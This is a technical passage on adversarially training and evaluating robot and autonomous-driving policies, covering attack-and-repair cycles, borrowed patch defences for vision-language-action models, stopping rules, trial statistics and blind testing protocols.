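Each adversarially trained policy crashed least often under attacks from the generator it was trained with, so testing only on those attacks would have overstated its robustness. The SAGE-trained policy had the second-lowest crash rate under both of the other generators. The policy trained on rule-based attacks had the lowest crash rate in ordinary traffic, but it drove about a third slower than the one trained on recorded traffic and completed less of the route. Worst-case training can cause this kind of over-caution.

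Nie and colleagues credit the gradual curriculum with preserving performance in ordinary traffic. Their ablation tests changed the generator but not the curriculum, so they don't show how much it contributed.

### Retraining on ScenGE's scenes

A single round of retraining can also produce large gains. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents ScenGE, which starts from a written description instead of a traffic log. A language model generates a threat, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a truck. A gradient search then adjusts the paths of four background vehicles to block the car's view and its room to escape. In the CARLA simulator, these scenes caused crashes in 82% of rollouts on average across three driving policies.

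Liu and colleagues trained one of the policies on eight routes for each of eight traffic situations and tested it on the other two routes for each. Its crash rate was 3.1% after training on scenes from ScenGE, 4.3% with scenes from ChatScene, another language-model method, and 13.5% to 21.6% with scenes from four older methods. The paper's text describes the 3.1% as a reduction, but its table lists it as the crash rate. If the test used ten scenes per route, ScenGE and ChatScene differ by only about two crashes in 160 scenes.

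They also ran the policy on 2,700 real images from the nuScenes driving dataset. After retraining, its path was 21.7% closer to the recorded path. This suggests some of what it learned carries over to real images, but a recorded image sequence doesn't change with the car's actions, so the test can't show whether the policy crashes less often.

In a separate test on a closed road, a real vehicle failed to react in time to an emerging pedestrian in 11 of 15 trials, which is evidence that the threat is realistic. The test did not use the retrained policy, so it does not show whether retraining helped on the road. Liu and colleagues also do not describe a second attack on the retrained policy.

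### One agent alters scenes and another repairs the policy

RALLY, a robot manipulation method from Yoo and colleagues, alternates attack and repair for eight cycles on LIBERO tasks, and they also apply it to RoboTwin. The attacking agent, Alice, sees the policy's code and rollouts and can change a scene partway through a rollout. For example, if the code locates objects only at the start, Alice can move one afterward. A second agent, Bob, then has up to two attempts to repair the code.

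Bob's new policy replaces the old one only if it succeeds more often in Alice's scene and no less often in any earlier scene. Alice's scene is added to the stored set of scenes even if retraining fails, so later policies must be tested in it too.

The table compares ways of choosing the practice scenes on 12 tasks. It gives average success on three perturbed versions of LIBERO that neither agent had seen.

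| Source of practice scenes | Success |
|---|---|
| Original scenes only | 67% |
| Random changes | 67% |
| Random changes that the policy survives about half the time | 66% |
| A language model that sees only success rates | 67% |
| Alice, seeing rollouts but not code | 70% |
| Alice, seeing rollouts and code | 82% |

Random changes gave no improvement, so extra practice alone did not help. Most of the gain came from letting the opponent read the policy's code. A VLA consists of numerical parameters instead of readable code, so the rise of about three points without code access may better indicate how much such an opponent could help a VLA. Gradients could supply some of the missing information, but the study tested only code policies.

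The repaired policy also worked better on a real Franka arm, although all the repairs were made in simulation. The arm put a can in a box in all 20 trials, up from 8 before the cycles with Alice. With the can hidden from the scene camera, successes rose from 0 to 14 out of 20. When a person moved the target during the trial, they rose from 0 to 20. These gains are far too large to be due to chance, but they come from one task on one arm.

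### Eight generations of attacking and defending programs

Benaharon and colleagues' agents change software instead of scenes. Attackers send false sensor readings or commands within the robot's system, and each generation tests one shared defence against five attackers. These attacks are outside the bin-picking threat model, but the study records in detail how both sides adapt. It ran eight generations for a car on a 60-metre route and eight for a humanoid walking three metres, all in simulation.

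The car reached its goal in 18 of 40 matches, ran out of time in 16 and crashed in 6. After the attacker disabled the recovery program in generation 4, the defender changed how the program handled commands. In generation 6, another attacker made the car appear to have reached its goal, and the car ran out of time. The defender added a check on arrival and solved the problem by generation 8.

For the humanoid, Benaharon and colleagues also ran each attack without the defence and each defence without an attack. These controls allow a measure of recovery:

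$$\rho=\frac{q_{\text{both}}-q_{\text{attack}}}{q_{\text{clean}}-q_{\text{attack}}}$$

Here q is the quality of the walk. If an attack lowers quality from 1.0 to 0.2 and the defence brings it back to 0.6, the recovery is 0.5. With this measure, a defence does not score well just because the attack was harmless.

None of the eight defences impaired the robot's undisturbed walk, but they provided little protection. Thirty of the 40 attacks worked against the undefended robot, and with a defence it completed only 11 of 90 walks under those 30 attacks. In generation 4, the defender tightened its limit on reported tilt from 0.35 to 0.22 radians, and the robot then completed two of three walks under a false-tilt attack. A later attack stayed below the defence's threshold by adding small errors to the reported rate of turning. The study ran only one series of generations on each robot and showed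 no lasting robustness on either.

### How much of the full cycle has anyone tested?

The table shows how much of the full cycle each project covers. It includes GSWorld because that project ran several DAgger rounds in a reconstructed scene.

| Project | Scene | Searched attacks | Repeated rounds | Retest on a real robot or vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignADV | Rebuilt from traffic logs | Yes | Yes | No |
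| SAGE | Rebuilt from traffic logs | Yes | Yes | No |
| ScenGE | Written from text prompts | Yes | No | Real vehicle, but not the retrained policy |
| RALLY | Ready-made | Yes | Yes, 8 | Yes |
| Program-level self-play | Ready-made | Yes | Yes, 8 | No |
| GSWorld | Reconstructed from real scenes | No, used the policy's own failures | Yes | Yes |

None of these projects combines a reconstructed scene, a search for attacks, several rounds of attack and retraining, and a retest on a real robot. RALLY lacks only the reconstructed scene, and GSWorld lacks only the attack search. Their results make the combination plausible, but they don't show that repeated attacks in a digital twin of a real workplace make a robot more reliable there.

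### Cycling between weaknesses and forgetting old attacks

Alternating between attack and retraining can cycle without making the policy more robust. Suppose a policy uses a head camera and a wrist camera, and its failure rate equals the weight it gives to whichever camera has a patch in view. If it relies entirely on the head camera, a patch in that camera's view makes it fail every time. Training on that attack alone shifts all the weight to the wrist camera, the next attack targets the wrist camera, and retraining shifts the weight back. Every new attack succeeds 100% of the time, however many rounds the team runs. Training on both attacks together leads to equal weights, and neither patch then causes failure more than 50% of the time.

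To detect cycling, a team should save the attacks from every round and test each new policy on all of them. If the failure rate under the first round's attacks falls after round 1 and rises again after round 2, the policy has lost the robustness it gained in round 1. If that rate falls again after round 3 while the failure rate under the second round's attacks rises, the policy is cycling. Benaharon and colleagues did not run this test but recommend it for future work.

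The remedy for both problems is to mix attacks from all earlier rounds, along with ordinary scenes, into each round of training. AlignADV keeps at most five hostile versions of each recorded scene and deletes the oldest. This saves space, but a team should keep the older versions for testing.

RALLY's rule that no old scene may get worse is a useful safeguard, but it can block good repairs when the results are noisy. Suppose the old and new policies both succeed 90% of the time in each of 20 stored scenes, and a team runs 20 independent rollouts of each policy per scene. The chance that the new policy scores no lower in all 20 scenes is about one in 20,000. Using the same starting states for both policies reduces the noise. A team can also pool each policy's 400 rollouts, reject the repair if overall success falls by more than about four percentage points, and rerun any single scene with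 a large drop.

### When the adversary stops finding anything new

When a search finds no new failures, the policy may be robust or the search may have become too weak. The team can check by running the same search on the original policy. If it no longer finds the old weaknesses there, the search is too weak. As a second check, the team can try a different search method or run the same one from new starting points.

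An adversary can also lose useful attacks by dropping them too early. In RALLY, Alice can no longer propose a type of change after two scenes of that type score almost nothing. In the humanoid study, the agent that assigns the attackers' roles dropped the false-tilt attack once the defence had improved, but a subtler attack on the same motion sensor appeared later. A team should therefore drop a type of attack only temporarily and try every type again before ending the rounds.

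Attacks that are too strong at the start cause a different problem, because a policy that always fails gets little guidance on how to improve. The sign is that the failure rate stays near 100% during training, even though the planner can solve the scenes. Gradually increasing the intensity and frequency of attacks, as SAGE does, is a reasonable remedy.

### When later rounds mostly find simulator errors

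Simulator errors can make up a larger share of the failures with each round. Suppose a search finds 100 failures, of which 90 are genuine and 10 come from a flaw that makes a scene impossible in the twin. If retraining fixes 80% of the genuine failures in each round and adds no new ones, 18 remain after the first round and about four after the second. The 10 false failures remain, so their share rises from 10% to 36% and then to 74%.

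The clearest sign that the attack is exploiting errors in the digital twin is that fewer of the attacked scenes make the real robot fail when a team recreates them. Failures that cluster around one patch of mesh or one extreme friction value also suggest such errors. The remedy is to correct the twin, remove the affected scenes from the training data and repeat the search.

Firm limits also help more than penalties that an adversary can outweigh. When Nie and colleagues removed the map limits from SAGE, the generator learned to send vehicles off the road, and its penalty score for crossing lines rose from 1.1 to 11.7. A weighted penalty brought the score down to 1.5, and treating map violations as invalid before judging anything else restored it to 1.1. The equivalent in the bin task is to reject any scene where objects overlap or the plug starts inside a wall, however much the scene increases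 the loss.

### A stopping rule

A fixed number of rounds is a budget, not evidence that the policy is ready. The team should set its target and its search budget before the first round, so that it can't stop at a lucky result. It can then stop once all of these conditions hold in two successive rounds:

1. A new search with the full budget finds a failure rate below the target. The team measures this rate in fresh rollouts of solvable scenes.
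2. Failure under the saved attacks has not risen by more than chance would explain.
3. Clean performance is within the agreed limit, including speed and any skill the task needs, such as telling colours apart.
4. The same search still defeats the original policy.
5. Most of the attacked scenes that the team recreates also make the real robot fail.

The fifth condition can be tested only if the search finds enough failures. If it finds almost none, the team should recreate the hardest scenes from the search and check that the robot succeeds in them.

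The number of rollouts needed for the first condition depends on the target. If none of 300 independent rollouts fails, the true failure rate in those scenes is below about 1% with 95% confidence. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 20% to 15% between two rounds requires about 900 rollouts of each policy, so a five-point drop in a test of 100 rollouts is weak evidence of progress.

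A team should also stop if the failure rate under new attacks hasn't clearly improved for three rounds, even though the search and the twin both pass their checks. More of the same training is then unlikely to be the best use of time, and the remaining failures may require a better expert, another camera or a mechanical guard. If clean performance keeps falling, the team should return to the last policy that met the limit and reconsider which changes the adversary may make.

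## Testing the retrained robot

A team that has met its stopping rule still needs a final test, because it used the earlier results to decide what to train on and when to stop. It should freeze the policy first, then use new starting states and run six tests in this order:

1. Clean performance, in undisturbed scenes.
2. The attack used in training, made against the original policy.
3. The same attack, made anew against the retrained policy.
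4. Kinds of attack that were not part of training.
5. Attacks on all cameras at once.
6. The real robot.

The simulated tests come first because they need few resources, and a policy that fails one of them is not ready for hardware. In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, Zhang and colleagues ran some version of all six, and their results varied widely between tests.

### Borrowing a defence from other tasks

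The study asks whether retraining done for some tasks can protect a policy trained for others. Xu and colleagues' method, which trains the visual encoder on EDPA patches, takes 50,000 steps for each policy. Zhang and colleagues applied it to two OpenVLA-OFT policies, one for LIBERO-Spatial and one for LIBERO-Object, and recorded how the encoder's parameters changed:

$$\Delta_i=\theta_i^{\text{robust}}-\theta_i$$

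They then combined the two updates and added the result to the encoders of the policies for LIBERO-Goal and LIBERO-Long, with no adversarial training on those tasks. The combined update is

$$\Delta=\frac{r}{\lVert\bar\Delta\rVert}\,\bar\Delta,\qquad \bar\Delta=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Delta_i,\qquad r=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\lVert\Delta_i\rVert$$

where M is the number of updates and the double bars give an update's length. The average sets the direction, and the rescaling restores the length lost in averaging. If one update is (10, 0) and the other is (0, 10), their average is (5, 5), which is only 7.1 long. Rescaling turns it into (7.1, 7.1), with a length of 10. The real updates were almost at right angles too, with a cosine of 0.09. Their average length was 10.6, but their average was only 7.8 long, so the formula multiplied it by 1.352. Zhang and colleagues call the method SN-TRV.

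The table gives success rates for different multiples of the average update, with the original EDPA patches in both camera views.

| Multiple of the average update | LIBERO-Goal | LIBERO-Long |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain average) | 76.6% | 62.0% |
| 1.25 | 91.8% | 74.6% |
| 1.352 (the formula) | 95.4% | 79.4% |
| 1.414 | 93.6% | 76.2% |
| 2 (sum of both updates) | 74.2% | 54.4% |

The plain average did worse on both suites than the LIBERO-Spatial update alone, which gave 87.2% and 68.6%. The formula's value gave the best results, but with 500 rollouts per figure, its lead over 1.414 could be due to chance. The simple sum also cut clean success to 86.4% and 76.8%. Two methods that combined the updates more selectively did worse than the formula. One kept only the parts of the encoder where the updates agreed most, and reached 89.4% and 70.6% after rescaling to the same length. The other, an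 existing method that calibrates merged parameters, reached 84.2% and 68.8%.

Borrowing works only between policies with the same encoder design and initial parameters, and it still requires a first round of adversarial training. It might save a team with twenty similar tasks most of the retraining, but a team with a single bin-picking task would gain nothing from it.

### Clean performance and the old patches

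The next table gives test results for three versions of each policy: the original, one retrained with EDPA patches on its own tasks, and one with the borrowed update. The old patches were optimised against the original policy.

| Tasks and policy | Clean | Old patch, scene camera | Old patch, wrist camera | Old patches, both | New patches, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, original | 97.2% | 88.8% | 61.4% | 22.2% | 22.2% |
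| Goal, retrained | 96.4% | 97.0% | 96.2% | 96.2% | 85.4% |
| Goal, borrowed | 97.2% | 97.0% | 97.2% | 95.4% | 81.2% |
| Long, original | 93.2% | 68.4% | 48.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Long, retrained | 92.6% | 86.8% | 90.8% | 85.2% | 43.8% |
| Long, borrowed | 92.4% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 79.4% | 46.6% |

On LIBERO-Long, the borrowed update lowered clean success by only 0.8 percentage points, but even with 500 rollouts, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 4.0 points to a gain of 2.4. A team should decide before testing how large a loss it can accept. If the true loss is zero, the team would need about 1,100 rollouts of each policy to have an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of three points.

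The drop in clean success also depends on the model. With π0, the borrowed update raised success on LIBERO-Long under EDPA from 32.8% to 71.4%, but clean success fell from 81.0% to 75.8%. Chance would produce such a drop about one time in 20. The clean test should also check for hidden losses, such as the loss of colour recognition caused by Watanabe and colleagues' first defence.

On LIBERO-Goal, both defended policies look almost fully protected against the old patches, which is useful to know if those patches are already in circulation. But an attack tuned to one set of parameters may fail against another simply because the parameters have changed, so this test cannot show how well the policies would resist new patches tuned to them.

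### The same attack, made anew

An adaptive attack removes that advantage. Zhang and colleagues optimised new EDPA patches against each defended policy, again for 50,000 steps. The policy retrained for LIBERO-Long fell from 85.2% to 43.8%, and the one retrained for LIBERO-Goal from 96.2% to 85.4%.

Under the old patches, retraining gained about 75 points over the original policies on each suite. Under the new patches, the gain was 63 points on LIBERO-Goal but only 34 on LIBERO-Long. Retraining still helped on both suites, but testing with only the old patches would have made its benefit on the longer tasks look more than twice as large.

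The old patches can also give the wrong ranking. On LIBERO-Long, the retrained policy led the borrowed defence by 5.8 points under the old patches and trailed it by 2.8 points under the new ones. The second gap could be due to chance, so the two seem about equally robust there.

Using the same number of steps for the new attack is a reasonable minimum. But a retrained policy may give the search weaker gradients, and the same number of steps would then produce a weaker patch. A team should check that the attack's loss has levelled off, repeat the search from several random starting patches and report the most harmful result.

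### Attacks that were not part of training

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a defence also works against other attacks by running OpenVLA under both EDPA and AGSD, the patch that draws the policy's attention to itself. They compared EDPA training with SARF, which also corrects the policy's attention. Without a patch, the original policies succeeded in 79.2% of rollouts on LIBERO-Goal and 53.8% on LIBERO-Long.

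| Defence | Goal, EDPA | Goal, AGSD | Long, EDPA | Long, AGSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| EDPA training | 60.4% | 2.8% | 27.6% | 1.0% |
| EDPA training, borrowed | 59.2% | 2.0% | 27.4% | 0.8% |
| SARF | 74.6% | 73.0% | 46.0% | 43.2% |
| SARF, borrowed | 72.4% | 71.8% | 44.0% | 43.2% |

EDPA training gave almost no protection against AGSD, and borrowing the update carried over this weakness as well as the strengths. SARF did well against both attacks. But all the patches in this table were made against the original policies, and patches made against the retrained policies would probably lower the SARF figures too. AGSD and SARF come from the same paper by Zhang and colleagues, so AGSD is a less independent test of SARF than EDPA is. Ideally, someone outside the team would choose which attack to hold back for testing.

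An attack can test a defence only if it harms the undefended policy. Wang and colleagues tested a defence that checks camera images against the robot's joint readings, using π0 on LIBERO-Object. Without the defence, π0 succeeded in 95% of rollouts with no patch, 95% with an EDPA patch and 97% with a UPA-RFAS patch. Because these patches did no harm, the 98% success rate with the defence under either patch is little evidence that the defence works. A third attack, VLA-Hijack, cut success to 25% without the defence, so the 97% success rate with the defence is much better evidence.

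Attacks with the same name can also differ in strength. On LIBERO-Goal, π0 succeeded in 94% of rollouts under Wang and colleagues' EDPA patch but only 49.6% under Zhang and colleagues' EDPA patches. Wang and colleagues had optimised their patch on other tasks, while Zhang and colleagues had optimised theirs against the target policy.

The held-back attack should also be a different kind of attack, not just a different pattern. Wang and colleagues added an image of a second robot arm to the scene, which looks natural but confuses the policy about where its own arm is. They measured each detector by the chance that it scores an attacked image higher than a clean one, so guessing gets 0.5. On OpenVLA, a detector called Jedi, which looks for regions with unusual image statistics, averaged 0.93 to 0.98 on seven kinds of patch but 0.50 on the extra arm, a weakness that the patch tests alone had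 not revealed. The joint-reading check scored 0.97 on the arm.

### All cameras at once

As with the patterned tablecloth, attacking both views did more harm than the separate effects would suggest. The original LIBERO-Long policy succeeded in 68.4% of rollouts with a patch in only the scene camera's view and 48.2% with a patch in only the wrist camera's view. With patches in both views, it succeeded in 10.0%, compared with about 35% if each patch had removed its share of the successes independently. A policy with one clean view can apparently make up for much of the damage in the other.

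Both defences largely removed this extra harm under the old patches. The borrowed update gave 86.2% and 87.6% with one patch and 79.4% with two, close to the 82% expected if the patches' effects were independent.

Even the new two-camera test could have been stronger. Zhang and colleagues optimised the patch for each camera separately and then showed both patches together, but an attacker could optimise one printed sheet for both views at once, as OAPA does.

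### Printed patches on a real arm

Zhang and colleagues repeated part of the comparison on a PiPER arm with π0 policies and printed EDPA patches. For each task, they used updates from two other tasks. They ran 100 trials per task in each condition, varying object positions and camera viewpoints.

| Task | Original, no patch | Original, patch | One borrowed update, patch | Rescaled average, patch | Retrained on the task, patch |
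|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 82% | 29% | 35% | 55% | 59% |
| Open a drawer | 70% | 22% | 28% | 47% | 50% |
| Stack a cube | 64% | 18% | 25% | 41% | 43% |
| Long task | 56% | 12% | 22% | 40% | 42% |
| Average | 68.0% | 20.3% | 27.5% | 45.8% | 48.5% |

With 400 trials in each condition, the rise from 20.3% to 45.8% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19 to 32 points, so it is clearly not due to chance. The 2.7-point gap between borrowing and full retraining could be random variation.

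However, the physical trials stop at the second kind of test. The account of them does not describe printing new patches to attack the defended policies. In simulation, such patches had removed more than half of the gain on long tasks. The account gives the success rate without a patch only for the original policies, so it does not show whether either defence made the real robot worse at its ordinary work. The trials also had no control with a plain or random patch of the same size.

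A fuller test would run the original and retrained policies in four conditions: no patch, a random patch, the old patch and a new patch. Running each policy 100 times in each condition would take 800 trials, or about 27 hours of robot time at two minutes per trial.

In the SARF trials, the printed patches ranged from 5 to 20 cm across, so the largest had 16 times the area of the smallest. A team that tests such a range should report the results for each size separately, because an average could hide consistent failure at the largest size.

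### What 20 trials can show

Most real-robot tests are much smaller. In Dong and colleagues' bump test, the policy trained on ordinary paths succeeded on the first attempt in 5 of 20 trials, and the policy trained on disturbed paths did so in 12 of 20. Fisher's exact test calculates how often chance would produce a gap this large.

Suppose the training made no difference. The 17 successes would then fall at random among the 40 trials, and the probability that exactly k of them belong to the first policy is

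$$P(k)=\frac{\binom{20}{k}\binom{20}{17-k}}{\binom{40}{17}}$$

where each bracket counts the ways to choose the lower number of items from the upper number. This gives 0.0220 for k = 5, 0.0042 for k = 4 and 0.0005 for k = 3, and smaller values of k add almost nothing. The total is 0.027. An equally large gap in the other direction is just as likely, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.054.

The p-value of 0.054 is just above the usual limit of 0.05, and one more success for the second policy would have lowered it to 0.025, so it does not prove that the training failed. The result is compatible with a gain of almost nothing or of more than 50 percentage points. A third policy, trained on disturbed paths with splat rendering, also succeeded 12 times. Pooling the second and third policies gives 24 successes in 40 trials, against 5 in 20 for the first policy, and a p-value of about 0.014. But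 this calculation treats the two policies as independent evidence, although they faced the same 20 starting positions.

Shared starting positions allow a better test, McNemar's, which counts only the positions where one policy succeeded and the other failed. If the new policy won seven of these and lost none, the p-value would be 0.016. If it won 12 and lost five, the p-value would be 0.14. Dong and colleagues report only the totals, 12 successes for the new policy and five for the old, which fit both cases, so a reader cannot tell which is closer to the truth. Publishing the result for each starting position would be easy and could settle this.

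Large effects need few trials. On a WidowX arm, Wang and colleagues' defence raised success under a printed patch from 5 of 20 to 16 of 20, for a p-value of about 0.001. For smaller effects, the number of trials n for each policy is approximately

$$n=\frac{\Big(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\Big)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates and p̄ is their average. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. The table shows the result for a policy that starts at 60%.

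| Success rate after retraining | Trials needed for each policy |
|---|---|
| 90% | 32 |
| 80% | 82 |
| 70% | 356 |
| 65% | 1,471 |

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the same figure of 356 trials for distinguishing a 60% success rate from 70%. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of trials, so almost no hardware test can reliably detect a five-point gain. The survey also calculates that after 20 successes in 20 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 13.9%, with 95% confidence.

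### Stopping early and using simulated results

Running 20 trials and then adding more if the p-value is slightly too high makes false positives more likely. With a standard large-sample test, checking at the 5% level after each of five equal batches gives about a 14% chance of finding a difference where none exists. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) provides a test that allows repeated checks up to a maximum set beforehand. The test needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier methods of this kind.

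A later method also accepts partial credit, such as half a point for grasping the plug but dropping it. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, keep a running evidence score X that starts at 1. After each pair of trials, they update it:

$$X_n=X_{n-1}\big[1+\xi\,(r_{\text{new}}-r_{\text{old}})\big]$$

Here r is each policy's score between 0 and 1, and ξ is a stake between 0 and 1 that the program sets from earlier results. If the new policy is no better, X does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The team can stop and declare an improvement as soon as X reaches 20. With the stake fixed at 0.5 for simplicity, each clear win multiplies X by 1.5 and each clear loss halves it, so eight wins without a loss are enough. With one loss, it takes ten wins. On existing robot data, the method needed up to 70% fewer trials than a fixed-size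 test.

Simulation can further reduce the hardware work. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) studies how to combine many simulated results with a few real ones while keeping a valid confidence interval. A simple version tests the policy on some of the same scenes in the twin and on the robot, then uses the difference to correct the twin's average. Suppose the retrained policy succeeds in 70% of 2,000 attacked scenes in the twin. The team recreates 50 of these scenes, chosen at random, and the policy succeeds in 72% of them in the twin but 60% on the robot. The corrected estimate is 70% − (72% − 60%) = 58%. This is more precise than an estimate from the 50 real trials alone only if the twin and the robot usually give the same result in the same scene. A high correlation between policies' average scores in the twin and on the robot does not guarantee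 that.

### Blind operators and fixed disturbances

No calculation can correct a biased trial. An operator who knows which policy is new may place the plug in a slightly easier position, push it more gently or count a doubtful grasp as a success. Lighting and gripper wear also change over a day, so if all the old policy's trials run in the morning and the new one's in the afternoon, a difference in results could come from either the policy or these changes.

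*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) describes a protocol that deals with both problems. The evaluators did not know which policy they were running. They ran trials in bundles, trying every policy once, in random order, from the same starting state. Before each trial, the evaluator matched the scene to a reference image laid over the live camera view. Evaluators scored each rollout by answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple. Other people rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 rollouts and disagreed with the recorded success in 2.3% of cases. Errors at that rate could hide or create a two-point gain but matter little for a 25-point gain.

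The study also corrected for multiple comparisons. Four policies allow six pairwise comparisons, so the study tested each at a significance level of 0.05 ÷ 6, or about 0.8%, to keep the overall chance of a false positive below 5%.

Physical disturbances need a schedule as well. In the tests of RePO-VLA, Liufu and colleagues followed a schedule, written in advance, that set the type of disturbance, its approximate size and the stage of the task at which it would occur. Timing the disturbance by task stage instead of by the clock keeps the comparison fair, because after five seconds a fast policy may be lifting the plug while a slow one is still approaching it. Each trial had exactly one disturbance. The team chose and froze the policies before testing began and served each one through a numbered network port, and someone who took no part in the trials kept the list of which policy was on which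 port.

In the bin-picking test, one entry might read "move the plug 8 cm towards the left wall when the gripper is 5 cm away". A small motorised pusher would repeat this movement more exactly than a hand. Patches can carry code numbers so that the operator does not know which are optimised and which are random.

*RoboArena* (2025) extends blind testing to multiple institutions. Evaluators choose their own tasks and compare two policies without knowing which is which. More than 600 such episodes were combined into a ranking of seven policies. A ranking does not give the failure rate that a factory needs, so a team must also report success rates under stated conditions. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) also recommends several measures besides success and a description of how the robot failed. Two policies that each fail in 20% of trials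 are not equally safe if one stops short of the bin and the other hits the bin's wall.

### A checklist for judging a claim of robustness

1. Does the claim state what the adversary could change, by how much and with what knowledge, and did the test use the full permitted range?
2. How badly did the attack harm the undefended policy? If it did little harm, a high score with the defence is not evidence.
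3. Did the team make a new attack after the last training step, with at least the original budget and several starting points? If not, the claim covers only known attacks.
4. Did the test include a kind of attack that was absent from training, preferably chosen by someone else?
5. Did the attack reach every camera that the threat model allows, all at the same time?
6. What is the retrained policy's clean success rate, both in simulation and on the robot, and did the clean tasks require every skill the job needs?
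7. Is there a control for the attack, such as a random patch of the same size, and one for the training, such as the same amount of ordinary or randomly varied data?
8. Did the real robot face the new attacks, or only the old ones?
9. Does the report give the number of successes and trials, a confidence interval and the results for each starting state?
10. Did the team fix the number of trials in advance or use a test designed for early stopping, and did it allow for the number of comparisons?
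11. Were the operators blind to the policy, with the order randomised and the disturbances scheduled?
12. What was the result on the worst task and the worst kind of attack? An average of 80% can include a task on which the robot always fails.
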